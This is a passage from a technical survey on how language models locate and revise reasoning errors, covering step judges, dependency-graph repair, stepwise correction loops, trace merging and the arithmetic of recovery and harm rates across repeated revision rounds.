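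Of PRO's three components, the choice among candidates mattered most in the ablations. Without it, the F1 of Qwen2.5-32B on GSM8K fell from 79.1 to 57.8, lower than the 68.6 with all three components removed. So outgoing evidence seems to hurt more than it helps unless something then traces the error it signals back to a source. GoV reached 79.3 with the same model and none of these components, which suggests that prompts and other details matter about as much as the theory.

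The judge may matter more than the method. In 2024, o1-mini scored 93.2 on the same GSM8K problems by reading whole solutions, higher than any result in the table. Most recent comparisons of methods use weaker judges, so the advantage of a complicated method could shrink or disappear with the best models of 2026.

### The base-rate trap

Accuracy is a misleading measure for a step judge because most steps in most traces are correct. In *LUCID*, Murugaboopathy, Daoud and Jerzak (2026) had GPT-5-mini rate steps from PRM800K as sound or unsound. Human annotators had rated 91.6% of the 1,000 test steps as sound. The judge was too strict, so the researchers told it by how much and on which kinds of steps, then had it rate the steps again.

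The table gives the results, with two other judges for comparison. The counts follow from the reported rates.

| Judge | Accuracy | Unsound steps caught, out of 84 | Sound steps rejected, out of 916 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 79.0% | 18 | 144 |
| GPT-5-mini with feedback | 85.7% | 17 | 76 |
| Always answers "sound" | 91.6% | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen3.5-2B, trained for the task | 66.2% | 50 | 304 |

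The feedback raised the judge's accuracy by almost seven points, but the judge caught one fewer unsound step and still missed about 80% of them. Of the judges compared, the least accurate caught the most unsound steps and the most accurate caught none.

Murugaboopathy and colleagues state this limit clearly. On a balanced set of 84 sound and 84 unsound steps, the judge's accuracy rose only from 57.1% to 58.3%, where guessing would give 50%. The feedback made the judge less strict but no better at telling sound steps from unsound ones. They also report a 32% rise in the F1 for unsound steps, which came from fewer false alarms. They counted steps with a neutral human rating as unsound, so some of the missed steps may not contain a real mistake.

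For revision, false alarms matter as much as missed errors. Even after the feedback, 76 of the 93 steps that GPT-5-mini rejected were sound, so a model that rewrote every rejected step would mostly rewrite correct work. Longer traces are also more likely to contain a false alarm. If a judge wrongly rejects 5% of sound steps, independently of one another, a method that stops at the first rejection will wrongly report an error in about 40% of correct ten-step solutions.

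GPT-5-mini also became stricter as the trace went on. Across all 594,690 steps in the study, it rated slightly too many steps as sound in the first fifth of a trace. In the last fifth, it accepted only 59.9% of steps, while annotators accepted 92.1%. A single threshold for all steps would therefore produce most of its false alarms near the end.

### Translating steps into checkable code

A computer can check arithmetic without any of these biases if someone first translates the step into code. *VeryTrace* (Zhong, Tanriverdi and colleagues, 2026) has a model rewrite each trace in a small formal language in which every step names its premises. A program runs the calculations and checks that each premise appears earlier in the trace. It also tests conditions such as "the number of pens is a whole number" after each step. For deductions that the program can't run, another model judges whether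 the conclusion follows from the stated premises.

In the pen problem, the program would calculate 12 × 8, get 96 and report the error at n1. If the translation contained only the result, "86 pens", the program could not check the multiplication, but the whole-number condition would still fail at n3. The method therefore finds the source of an arithmetic error only if the translation preserves the calculation.

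The translator may also make a faulty trace look consistent, for instance by leaving out a condition that the trace violates. To reduce this risk, a model extracts the facts and conditions from the question before it receives the trace. With this separate stage, a Qwen reasoning model solved 27 of 30 AIME 2025 problems after up to five rounds of checking and repair, compared with 26 when one call did the whole translation. A difference of one problem is too small to show whether the separation helps.

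The same model solved 25 without any checking. These figures measure final answers, so they don't show how often VeryTrace found the source error. On questions about family relationships, where there is little to calculate, VeryTrace did no better than a method in which the model writes and answers its own checking questions (70.0% against 70.3%).

*When the Chain Breaks* extends outside checking to facts and logic. Its system searches the web for evidence about factual claims and translates inferences into formulas for Z3, a program that tests whether logical statements are consistent. If the evidence is missing or contradictory, the system marks the claim as an error and leaves the decision to the user. This policy catches more mistakes but also raises more false alarms, which is reasonable when a person reviews each one but risky when a model rewrites every marked step.

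## Revising a wrong step and what depends on it

After a checker reports a wrong step, the model has to replace it and update the steps that depend on it. Rewriting more than that may introduce errors into correct steps, and rewriting less leaves the solution with values that came from the original error.

### Repairing an error at a known location

Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023) tested error finding and error correction separately in *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*. They collected 2,186 traces that Google's PaLM 2 had written for five kinds of puzzle, including sorting words and tracking objects that people swap. For four of the five kinds, at least three people marked the first wrong step in each trace, and they almost always agreed.

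The models did much worse. GPT-4, the best of them, correctly identified the mistaken step, or reported that there was none, in 52.9% of cases when it judged one step at a time. PaLM 2 reached at most 24.7%.

To test repair, the researchers supplied the true location of the first wrong step and used a simple form of *backtracking*. A program deleted that step and everything after it. PaLM 2 then sampled up to eight replacements for the step, because it often repeated the original, and the program kept one that was different. The model finished the solution from there, always picking the most probable token. It received no description of the mistake. For comparison, the researchers also backtracked from random locations.

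| Task | Recovery rate: true location | Recovery rate: random location | Harm rate: true location | Harm rate: random location |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word sorting | 23.5% | 11.8% | 11.1% | 15.6% |
| Shuffled objects | 43.9% | 20.4% | 6.7% | 6.7% |
| Logical deduction | 36.9% | 21.6% | 11.4% | 13.3% |
| Multistep arithmetic | 18.0% | 10.6% | 0% | 8.9% |
| Matching brackets | 18.1% | 5.2% | 6.8% | 15.9% |

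Knowing the error's location clearly helps, but the paper's title slightly overstates the result. Even when the model was given the true location, most wrong answers stayed wrong. Using random locations corrected about half as many on most tasks, probably because any restart at or before the error gives the model another chance to get that step right. The harm rates are rough estimates, since most tasks had only 45 traces with a right answer.

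Whether this trade is worthwhile depends on how often the model was right to begin with. On the shuffled objects task, Tyen and colleagues calculated that backtracking would raise an initial accuracy of 50% to 68.6% but lower one of 99% to 92.8%. In simulations, a checker that correctly located the mistake 60% to 70% of the time was good enough for most tasks. The small checker they trained did so 6% to 38% of the time.

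Models have since become much better at locating errors, as o1-mini's score on ProcessBench shows, but small models still struggle. In *Correct Prediction, Wrong Steps?*, Ling, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave four recent small models mathematical solutions with inserted errors. The models located the first error 58% to 66% of the time, and telling them the correct final answer made almost no difference. This makes sense, because knowing that the profit should be 48 euros instead of 44 doesn't reveal which step was wrong.

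### How much to write again

In the earlier case, the model writes that the shop sold 70 pens (n3) instead of 72. Suppose it wrote the steps in the order n1, n3, n4, n2, n5, so that the cost comes after the error in the text.

| Scope of revision | Steps the model writes again | Steps it keeps | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole answer | all five | none | any correct step may come out wrong |
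| Everything from n3 onward | n3, n4, n2, n5 | n1 | the cost may come out wrong, and an error before n3 stays |
| n3 and its descendants | n3, n4, n5 | n1, n2 | a missing arrow leaves an old value in place |

A model can rewrite the whole answer without a graph and without knowing where the error is, and the rewrite can fix an error that the checker missed, such as a wrong n1. But Cheng and colleagues found that leaving the old answer in the prompt can make the model more likely to repeat the same mistake.

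Regenerating the reasoning from n3 onward requires knowing where to start, but not a graph of which steps depend on which. The starting point must be early enough to replace the source of the error, so in *Toward Adaptive Reasoning in Large Language Models with Thought Rollback* (2024), the model returns from a bad step to the earlier step that caused it.

Recomputing only a wrong step and its descendants (the steps that depend on it, directly or indirectly) saves work, but it requires building the dependency graph first. On a problem with five steps, building the graph takes more work than it saves. In a long trace the savings can be substantial, and rewriting fewer steps also leaves fewer chances for new errors. Suppose step 20 of 50 is wrong and has ten descendants, and each rewritten step has an independent 2% chance of being wrong. The chance of at least one new error is 64% if the model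 rewrites everything, 47% if it rewrites from step 20 onward, and 20% if it rewrites only step 20 and its descendants.

*Atomic Task Graph* (2026), a planning method for agents, takes the selective approach for a similar reason. It repairs the failed part of a plan and whatever that part affects, and freezes the rest, because replanning the whole task uses a lot of resources and can destroy valid work.

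### Missing arrows and stale values

Suppose the graph lacks the arrow n3→n4. The model corrects the number sold to 72, but the program finds no descendants to update, so the revenue stays at 140 euros and the profit at 44. A checker that looks only at the last step would accept the profit, since 140 − 96 is 44. An unnecessary arrow does less damage. If the graph wrongly contained n3→n2, the model would recalculate the cost and most likely get 96 euros again.

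Liu, Fu and Wu (2026), in *Diagnostic Analysis for Large Language Model Reasoning*, measured how well models draw the arrows for questions that combine two to four facts. When the models were given the correct steps and only had to add the arrows, Claude Sonnet 4.5 drew the exact graph for 98.6% of the questions and Llama 3.1 70B for 77.8%. Llama's most common mistake was to replace an intermediate dependency with a shortcut, often an arrow straight to the final question. In the pen problem, a model that drew n3→n5 instead of n3→n4 would recompute the profit after a correction to n3, but would use the old revenue.

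When the models had to break the question down themselves, Claude recovered 89% of the arrows and Llama 61%. On questions with four steps, Llama's figure fell to 34%. These graphs are much smaller than the graph of a long reasoning trace. If a correction has to pass along five arrows, and each has an independent 90% chance of being in the graph, all five will be there only 59% of the time.

Databases have a similar problem when someone deletes a fact that other entries depend on. *Graph-Mediated Large Language Model Systems in the Agentic Era* (2026) points to the Delete and Rederive algorithm, which first deletes everything that the change might affect and then restores whatever still has support. In the pen problem, if a program couldn't determine whether the cost depends on n3, it would discard the cost, and the model would then derive it again from n1.

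*From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions* (2026) also deliberately starts with too many suspect steps. Its method, for agents with stored memories, collects everything reachable from a faulty memory and then narrows the set. But it requires an explicit dependency, so a step isn't included merely because it comes later.

The model also has to retract the old step. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) evaluates the graph that remains after retractions and counts it as wrong if any remaining step is wrong. Adding 72 without retracting the old 70 is therefore not enough, because any step that still uses the 70 contains the same error.

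### Stepwise Correction

Wu, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs by Stepwise Correction*, turned regeneration from the first bad step into a loop:

1. The model writes a solution with marked steps.
2. For each step, a verifier reads the question and the solution up to that point, and estimates the probability that the step leads to the correct answer.
3. If no step scores below a threshold θ, the program accepts the solution.
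4. Otherwise, the program finds the first step below θ and gives the model its location and score. The model rewrites that step and everything after it.
5. The program returns to the verifier. After five rounds, it accepts the latest version even if a step still fails.

The verifier is an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Like Math-Shepherd, it was trained on labels that reflect how often continuations from a step reach the right answer. A correct step in a hard problem can therefore score low because most continuations go wrong later.

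With GPT-3.5 on GSM8K, the loop changed 13.7% of all answers from wrong to right and 5.3% from right to wrong, which raised accuracy from 78.6% to 87.0%. It therefore corrected about 64% of the initially wrong answers (the recovery rate) and spoiled about 7% of the initially right ones (the harm rate). Most of the benefit seems to come early, since GPT-4o averaged 92.3% on eight benchmarks after one round and 94.1% after five.

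Wu and colleagues also compared the loop with a version that rewrites the whole solution whenever the average score falls below the threshold. Stepwise revision did better on all five benchmarks, by 0.9 percentage points on GSM8K and 9.2 on MATH-500. But the two versions also differ in what triggers a revision. If four steps score 0.9 and one scores 0.3, the average is 0.78, so the whole-solution version accepts the trace while the stepwise one revises it. Some of the gain may therefore come from catching more errors.

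### How the loop goes wrong

If the verifier misses the source error, later rounds won't catch it either, because a step's score depends only on the question and the text up to that step, and the program keeps this text when it revises a later step. For example, if the verifier accepts a wrong count of 86 pens and first flags the 64.5 pens sold, each round rewrites the solution from n3 onward and keeps the 86.

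A false alarm can do even more damage. If the verifier rejects the correct 72 pens and the model writes 72 again, the same text gets the same score and fails again. The loop ends only when it reaches its limit or the model writes something the verifier accepts, such as 74. If the verifier accepts 74, the loop has replaced a right answer with a wrong one that passes every check.

Raising θ catches more errors but causes more false alarms. With GPT-3.5 on MATH-500, accuracy peaked at 56.9% with θ = 0.5 and fell slightly at higher values. At θ = 0.9, the loop ran for an average of 4.4 rounds.

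Locating the first error exactly seems not to matter much. When Wu and colleagues used Math-Shepherd as the verifier, GPT-3.5's average on the eight benchmarks fell only from 84.7% to 83.8%, although Math-Shepherd was poor at finding first errors on ProcessBench. As with random backtracking, a revision that starts too early still lets the model redo the wrong step.

Stopping as soon as a solution passes is riskier on hard questions. Let each new version be correct with probability q, independently of the others, and let the verifier accept 80% of correct versions and 30% of wrong ones. If the loop runs until a version passes, that version is correct with probability

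0.8q / (0.8q + 0.3(1 − q)).

This is 86% when q = 0.7 but only 23% when q = 0.1. The same verifier therefore gives much less assurance when the model is usually wrong.

A limit on the number of rounds guarantees that the loop ends, but Stepwise Correction then returns the latest version, even if an earlier one scored higher. Returning the best-scoring version would probably be safer. Stopping when the answer no longer changes is also unreliable, since PaLM 2 often repeated its wrong steps. Another option is to widen the revision, as in *GraSP* (2026), a method for agents that limits how much of a plan a local repair can change and replans the whole task if the repair fails.

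### Merging several traces

A model can also look for errors by comparing several solutions to the same question. Suppose four solutions to the pen problem give 72 pens sold and one gives 70. All five share the count of 96 pens, so a merged graph has one node for that count and two conflicting nodes for the number sold.

Yang, Lian and Li (2025), in *Multi-chain Graph Refinement and Selection for Reliable Reasoning in Large Language Models*, use estimated success rates to resolve such conflicts. In their main experiments, the model tries two approaches to a problem and samples each four times. It keeps the samples with the most confident answers, checks them for errors, and repairs steps where the approaches disagree. It then merges similar steps into one graph and estimates the probability W that each step succeeds.

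If a merged step has parents from two different chains, the method treats them as alternatives. With P1 and P2 as the parents' cumulative success rates, the step's own rate is

P = W × [1 − (1 − P1)(1 − P2)].

For example, one chain might calculate 72 pens from the total of 96, and another might calculate the same number from 9 boxes of 8. If both routes have a success rate of 0.9 and W is 1, the combined rate is 0.99. Parents from the same chain, such as the cost and the revenue, are both necessary, so the method multiplies their rates instead. It then chooses the answer with the highest cumulative rate. The formula assumes that the chains fail independently, which is optimistic when one model writes both, because it may misread the question the same way each time.

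CRAFT, a 2026 method by Ling and colleagues, relies on agreement between traces instead. The model writes five traces, and a program removes steps whose wording has unusually little in common with the rest. The model then draws a graph for each trace, and the program combines the graphs and averages each arrow's weight over the five traces. It drops arrows that average below 0.3, including every arrow that appears in only one trace, since those can average at most 0.2. Finally, the model writes a new solution from the remaining graph, one step at a time in topological order.

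Agreement among traces is only a rough sign of correctness. The graph filter removed 35% to 70% of the steps that had passed the wording filter, often because the traces had divided the problem differently. Ling and colleagues acknowledge that if most traces contain the same mistake, CRAFT keeps it and may discard the correct step.

### Graph, extra samples or selection

Both methods beat a majority vote in most comparisons, but they use more computation. Yang and colleagues drew eight samples for their method and five for the vote. CRAFT makes about 18 model calls per problem, compared with 10 for the vote. The ablations, in which the researchers remove one component at a time, are more informative.

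Removing the graph from the 2025 method lowered its accuracy from 85.8% to 84.3% on BBH and from 74.7% to 73.6% on MMLU-CF, a multiple-choice knowledge test. Removing either the success estimates or the verification lowered accuracy by 1.0 to 1.8 points. An ordinary chain of thought scored 78.3% on BBH and 69.6% on MMLU-CF, so the method kept most of its improvement without the graph.

CRAFT's graph seems to matter more than its use of multiple traces. Averaged over two models and four datasets, the full method scored 76.3%, compared with 73.9% with a single trace and 72.0% without the graph. The single-trace result is surprising, because a single trace can't be checked for agreement with others.

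The clearest case is GPT-5.4-nano on two sets of olympiad problems, where CRAFT adds no further checks after writing the new solution. CRAFT with one trace scored 48.8% on one set and 58.1% on the other, compared with 33.7% and 44.1% for an ordinary chain. Scores for the full method differed by up to about three points between the main experiment and the ablation, which is too little to explain these gains. Much of the benefit therefore probably comes from solving the problem a second time in small steps, with the first attempt as an outline.

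*Beyond Answer Voting* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) makes a cleaner comparison by giving its method, DDRG, and the majority vote the same three traces. DDRG aligns claims about the same quantity and sends up to three conflicts to a larger model, which doesn't see the vote. If the larger model refutes a claim that the majority answer depends on, and the evidence supports another candidate, DDRG removes that claim and everything that depends on it, keeps the other claims, and has the original model answer once more. Otherwise, it returns the majority answer.

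One GSM8K problem says that 30 bees leave a hive, 15 return and 60 more leave, and asks how many are still outside. The three traces gave 90, 15 and 75, and the tie-break selected 90. The verifier flagged that this answer left out the 15 bees that returned, and the revision gave the correct 75.

Such rescues were rare. On 4,868 questions, DDRG with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model corrected 63 of the vote's wrong answers but lost 29 of its right ones. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, it corrected 38 and lost seven. There was little sign that the graph produced these gains. On a subset of 160 questions, the vote got 116 right, full DDRG got 118, a version without the graph got 117, and a version that kept the graph but ignored whether the refuted claim was an ancestor of the answer got 119. These differences are too small to rank the versions.

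Most of DDRG's gain amounts to selecting a right answer that one of the traces already contained. When the Qwen model's vote was wrong but one of the three traces had the right answer, DDRG corrected 60 of 442 cases. When none of the traces had it, DDRG corrected only three of 864. Choosing the candidate that the verifier supported, without writing a new answer, corrected 85 wrong votes but made 54 correct ones wrong. Regeneration corrected fewer votes but made far fewer wrong, so it finished only three answers ahead of selection overall.

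## When repeated revision raises accuracy: the arithmetic

The correction methods above correct some wrong answers and make some right ones wrong. Whether accuracy rises overall depends on the recovery rate, the harm rate and the share of answers that were right to begin with. The worked examples below use invented rates to keep the arithmetic simple.

### One round

Let a be the accuracy before a round of revision, r the recovery rate and h the harm rate. Wrong answers make up a share 1 − a of the total, and the round repairs a fraction r of them. Right answers make up a share a, and the round breaks a fraction h of them. Therefore

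change in accuracy = (1 − a) × r − a × h.

Suppose a round of revision corrects 20% of wrong answers (r) and spoils 5% of right ones (h). If a model starts with 60 right answers out of 100, it corrects 8 and spoils 3, so its accuracy rises to 65%. If a model starts with 90 right answers, it corrects 2 and spoils 4.5 on average, so its accuracy falls to 87.5%. The rates are the same in both cases, but the second model has so few wrong answers to correct that its losses exceed its gains.

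Accuracy rises only if r/h is greater than a/(1 − a). Reitich (2026) points out in *Correction and Corruption* that this threshold is 3 at an accuracy of 75% and 19 at 95%. At 95%, a harm rate above 1/19, or about 5.3%, lowers accuracy even if revision corrects every wrong answer. A procedure that helps one model can therefore hurt a more accurate one, even if the recovery and harm rates are the same for both.

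The formula is an accounting identity, so it holds for any set of answers graded before and after a round. But the two accuracies alone don't determine the two rates. In experiments by Huang and colleagues, one round of unaided revision lowered GPT-4's score on 200 GSM8K problems from 191 to 183. Reitich notes that GPT-4 might have changed 8 right answers to wrong ones and corrected none, or changed 17 right answers to wrong ones and corrected all 9 that were wrong at the start. The recovery rate could be anything from 0% to 100%.

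### Many rounds

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*, extend the formula to repeated revision by assuming that both rates stay the same in every round. The right answers after round t are the earlier right answers that survived plus the wrong ones that the model repaired:

a_t = (1 − h) × a_(t−1) + r × (1 − a_(t−1)) = r + (1 − r − h) × a_(t−1).

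Accuracy stops changing when a_t equals a_(t−1), which happens at the fixed point

a* = r/(r + h).

With the rates above, this is 0.20/0.25, or 80%. Each round multiplies the distance from the fixed point by 1 − r − h, here 0.75, so

a_t = a* + (1 − r − h)^t × (a_0 − a*).

| Rounds | Start at 60% | Start at 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65.0% | 87.5% |
| 2 | 68.8% | 85.6% |
| 3 | 71.6% | 84.2% |
| 5 | 75.3% | 82.4% |
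| 10 | 78.9% | 80.6% |
| Limit | 80% | 80% |

The recursion has the same form as the bound that Dziri and colleagues derived for long chains, with rounds in place of steps.

Yang and colleagues call the fixed point an upper bound, but this is true only for a model whose accuracy starts below it. If accuracy starts higher, the fixed point is a lower bound, and repeated revision reduces accuracy towards it. They observed this when they used the prompt "Are you sure?" with Llama 3 8B on GSM8K.

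The starting accuracy doesn't affect the limit. Even if the model started with a right answer to every question, accuracy would fall to 80% with endless revision. Yang and colleagues tested this with Llama 3 8B by planting right and wrong first answers in chosen proportions, from 0% to 100% right. Accuracy converged to the same value each time.

Two models can also have the same limit but approach it at very different speeds. With a recovery rate of 4% and a harm rate of 1%, the limit is again 80%, but a model that starts at 60% reaches only 64.5% after five rounds. A small gain in the first few rounds therefore doesn't show that the limit is low.

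### Reshuffling

At 80% accuracy, each round in the example corrects 20% of the wrong answers and makes 5% of the right ones wrong. Each group is 4% of all answers, so accuracy stays at 80% even though 8% of the answers change between right and wrong.

*Reshuffling* refers to the repairs and breakages in a round that cancel each other out. If a round repairs a share R of all answers and breaks a share B, the reshuffled share is twice the smaller of R and B. At 60% accuracy, the round repairs 8% of all answers and breaks 3%, so 6% are reshuffled and the other 5% are a net gain. At the fixed point, repairs equal breakages, so all the changes in correctness are reshuffling.

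In this example, a right answer lasts 20 rounds on average and a wrong one lasts five. Over many rounds, the answer to a given question is therefore right in about 20 of every 25, and whether the user receives a right answer depends on when the process stops.

Solving each question again from scratch is an extreme case of revision. Suppose a model has a 70% chance of getting any question right, whatever it answered before. Its recovery rate is then 70%, its harm rate is 30% and its fixed point is 70%. In every round, 42% of its answers change between right and wrong, but its expected accuracy stays the same. Revision is useful only if it does better than this, so the model must use its previous answer to raise its chance of being right.

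Accuracy can stay flat across rounds of revision because the model has stopped changing its answers, or because its corrections and new errors cancel out. *Self-Correcting Large Language Models* (2025) reports that accuracy generally levelled off after one or two rounds on multiple-choice and open-ended questions. The model rarely changed its multiple-choice answers, even the wrong ones, but it kept changing its open-ended answers and turned right ones wrong at an increasing rate.

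### How well the recursion fits

Yang and colleagues tested their theory on eight models, including GPT-4 Turbo and several open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The eight datasets included GSM8K, programming tasks, and yes/no questions about a text. The researchers measured the starting accuracy and both rates in a single round, used them to predict accuracy in later rounds, and compared the predictions with five actual rounds. They sampled five answers per question to reduce noise.

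The predicted curves ran close to the measured ones, and accuracy approached the predicted limit without crossing it. This is a good result for a formula with only three inputs, all measured in advance. But the paper shows the fit only in plots and doesn't report the average error. The researchers also ran only some of the 64 combinations of model and dataset, because running them all would have cost too much. Many other formulas would also produce a curve that rises and then flattens over five rounds, so matching one isn't a very demanding test.

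The paper's formula for estimating the recovery rate on multiple-choice questions is also missing a division by the probability of a wrong answer. If 60% of answers are right and the true recovery rate is 20%, the printed formula gives 8%. The omission may be only a misprint.

The arithmetic depends most on the rates staying constant from round to round. Yang and colleagues put only the latest answer in the prompt, so the model couldn't tell whether it was in round two or round five. This makes it reasonable to assume constant chances for a single question, though some wrong answers may still be easier to repair than others. The average over many questions could still change. The paper plots both rates by round for Llama 3 8B and finds that they barely changed, but it doesn't check the other models.

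### Questions of unequal difficulty

Suppose a model has 100 wrong answers. It can never fix 50 of them, and in each round it has a 40% chance of fixing each of the others that is still wrong. Assume the harm rate is zero. Round one repairs 20 answers, so the measured recovery rate is 20%. Only 30 of the remaining 80 are fixable, so round two repairs 12, fewer than the 16 it would repair if the recovery rate stayed at 20%.

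| Round | Recovery rate in that round | Total repaired | Total predicted from round one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20 | 20 |
| 2 | 15% | 32 | 36 |
| 3 | 10.6% | 39 | 49 |
| 5 | 4.6% | 46 | 67 |
| 10 | 0.4% | 50 | 89 |
| Limit | 0% | 50 | 100 |

The model repairs the easier wrong answers first, so the hard ones make up a growing share of what is left, even though the model hasn't become worse at revision. Fragile right answers also tend to break first, which lowers the harm rate over time. Yang's theory allows for this by giving each question its own rates and its own limit. The problem arises when one pair of average rates has to describe all questions in every round.

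*Large Language Model Guided Self-Debugging Code Generation* (2025) measured what share of the still unsolved coding problems each new attempt solved, and found that this share fell roughly exponentially. A GPT-4 model gained almost nothing from the third attempt, while a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters still made useful repairs in the fifth.

Difficulty probably isn't the only cause. In *The Debugging Decay Index* (2025), the models did better when they abandoned a failing program at a calculated point and started over. Llama 3.1 8B, for example, rose from 72.6% to 82.8%. If later attempts had failed only because the remaining problems were harder, starting over shouldn't have helped. More likely, a failed attempt in the context lowers the chance of solving the same problem, as Cheng and colleagues found for wrong solutions in mathematics. Difficulty also can't easily explain the rising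 rate of broken answers in *Self-Correcting Large Language Models*, because that rate should fall if the most fragile answers break first.

The mix of fixable and unfixable errors differs between models too. In *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026), a DeepSeek model's correction rate levelled off at 20% after one round, while GPT-3.5 and a Claude model were still improving in the third round and reached 68% and 61%. Calculation mistakes made up 62% of GPT-3.5's errors but only 22% of DeepSeek's. The paper's explanation is that stronger models make fewer errors, but the ones they make are in the setup or the logic and are harder to fix on rereading. This is plausible, though the evidence comes from only three models.

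Rates estimated on one set of questions can therefore predict accuracy poorly on another. Reitich had a Mistral model solve arithmetic problems again after reading a Llama model's solution, and estimated the recovery and harm rates from problems at five levels of complexity. On new problems with the same mix of levels, the average rates predicted the final accuracy to within 0.8 percentage points. On sets with only one level, predictions from those rates were off by an average of 7.1 points, and using separate rates for each level reduced the error to 3.8.

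In another test, Reitich chained this step with a second one, in which a Qwen model checked the answer and replaced it if it looked wrong. Multiplying the two steps' rates gave a result close to the directly measured one on average, but off by up to 13 percentage points for some groups of problems. Whether an answer is currently right or wrong is a useful but incomplete summary of its history.

### What a perfect verifier can do

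If a perfect verifier stops revision as soon as an answer is right, the harm rate is zero and the fixed point is r/r, or 100%. Yang and colleagues state this as a corollary:

a_t = 1 − (1 − r)^t × (1 − a_0).

The corollary holds only if the rates are constant. Suppose the 100 wrong answers in the example came from a test with 400 questions. With a perfect verifier, accuracy rises from 75% to 87.5% and stays there, because rejecting the 50 unfixable answers doesn't help the model find better ones. The final accuracy now also depends on the starting accuracy, since the model gets an unfixable question right only if its first answer was right.

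Few questions have a recovery chance of exactly zero, because a model that samples its tokens can in principle write almost anything. But if the chance is one in a thousand per round, it takes about 690 rounds to have an even chance of repairing the answer. Accuracy still approaches 100% in the limit, but too slowly to be of practical use.

Yang and colleagues found that the formula still fit Llama 3 8B when they simulated a perfect verifier. However, some of their datasets are multiple-choice, so a model can eventually reach the right answer by guessing, which it can't rely on in open-ended problems. *Reflection or Re-Generation?* (2026) notes that with four options, a model that knows its last answer was wrong and picks one of the other three at random has a recovery rate of 33.3%. Five rounds of this with a perfect verifier would correct 87% of its wrong answers without any reasoning.

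### Revising only the suspect answers

Verifiers outside experiments make mistakes, but an imperfect one can still help if it mostly sends wrong answers for revision. Suppose a trigger, such as low confidence or a failed check, fires on a share w of the wrong answers and a share f of the right ones. The model revises only those answers and keeps the rest. The change in accuracy becomes

(1 − a) × w × r − a × f × h,

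and it is positive if

w/f > (a × h)/((1 − a) × r).

At 90% accuracy with the earlier rates, the right-hand side is 0.045/0.02, or 2.25, so the trigger must fire on wrong answers more than 2.25 times as often as on right ones for revision to raise accuracy. If it fires on 80% of the wrong answers and 20% of the right ones, accuracy rises by 0.7 percentage points, whereas revising everything would lower it by 2.5. Even a perfect trigger would add only 2 points, because the model repairs a fifth of its wrong answers.

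This assumes that r and h are the same for flagged answers as for the rest, which may not be true. A correct answer that the model gives with low confidence is probably easier to overturn than one it gives with high confidence. If so, the formula understates how good the trigger has to be.

A trigger that barely meets the condition raises accuracy very little. With feedback, the GPT-5-mini judge in *LUCID* rejected 20.2% of unsound steps and 8.3% of sound ones, a ratio of about 2.4. A trigger with these rates would raise accuracy from 90% to about 90.03%. Chen, Qu and Wang (2026), in *The Calibration Floor*, therefore count a trigger as useful only if it raises accuracy by at least one percentage point. In this example, even a trigger with no false alarms would have to flag at least half of the wrong answers to achieve that gain.

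A trigger can also do worse than revising every answer, so Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, compares triggers with both that and revising nothing. At 60% accuracy, revising every answer adds 5 points. Suppose a trigger fires on half the wrong answers and a tenth of the right ones. The ratio of those rates, 5, is good, but the trigger adds only 3.7 points because it misses too many wrong answers that the model could have repaired.

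With repeated rounds, the trigger also moves the fixed point, to

(w × r)/(w × r + f × h).

For the trigger that fires on 80% of wrong answers and 20% of right ones, this is about 94%, compared with 80% for revising everything. The calculation again assumes that nothing changes from round to round, which is especially doubtful here because a wrong answer that the trigger misses once may well be missed every time. In *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026), models judged their own answers less reliably as the rounds went on and broke more answers than they fixed. A confidence-based safeguard turned this into a net gain in nearly every round.

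*MarkovScale* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) sets the amount of revision separately for each question. Small networks, trained on graded answers from earlier runs, predict the model's chance of answering the question correctly at the first attempt, its recovery rate r and its harm rate h. If the first-attempt chance is above r/(r + h) plus a safety margin, the system skips revision. Otherwise, it revises until the estimated chance of a correct answer is high enough. In tests with three models on five benchmarks, it did better than existing voting and revision methods. The method accounts for differences in difficulty, but its predictions hold only if the training questions are similar enough to the new ones.

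### Combining many weak chains by vote

A vote across many chains of revision can still produce the right answer when the fixed point is low. Suppose that on one hard question r is 2% and h is 5%, so the model is more likely to break a right answer than to repair a wrong one. After many rounds, about 29% of the chains will have the right answer. If the other 71% are spread evenly over ten different wrong answers, each gets about 7% of the votes, and the right answer wins easily. But if 40% of the chains have the same wrong answer, that answer wins.

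Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Self-Evolving Reasoning*, tested this idea with an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model. In each round, the model checks its latest solution and then writes a new one, whatever the check concluded. On the 60 problems of AIME 2024 and 2025, a majority vote over 128 fresh attempts had failed on nine, each of which the model solved less than 5% of the time. The researchers ran 64 chains per problem for up to 80 rounds and voted over the answers from the last ten rounds. This solved five of the nine, including one that the model had never solved in its 128 fresh attempts.

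On these problems, the most common answer among fresh attempts is wrong, so voting over more of them only makes that answer more certain to win. Revision changes which answer is most common. It also raised the average accuracy of single chains across all the problems, from 82.8% to 89.3% on AIME 2024 and from 74.4% to 83.4% on AIME 2025, so the benefit didn't come from voting alone.

On two of the five rescued problems, the chains soon settled at a high share of right answers. On another two, they settled just as quickly but with many wrong answers left. On the last, they were still improving slowly after dozens of rounds. One pair of rates can't describe all five problems, though each may follow the recursion with its own pair.

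Liu and colleagues also tried using the model's own checks to determine when to stop. This version accepted a solution after five passes in a row and abandoned the chain after ten failures in a row. It solved only two of the nine problems, because some chains were abandoned too early and others ended with a wrong answer. When the checks are this unreliable, a chain that continues can still recover from a mistaken check.

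Each round takes two calls to the model, so running 64 chains for 80 rounds takes more than 10,000 calls for one problem, compared with 128 for the vote that failed.

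## Experiments in which a model revises its answer unaided

Researchers have disagreed since 2023 about whether a model's answers become more accurate when it revises them unaided. Some experiments used the correct answers in their procedure, and some used grading programs that counted a change of format as a change of answer.

### The dispute of 2023

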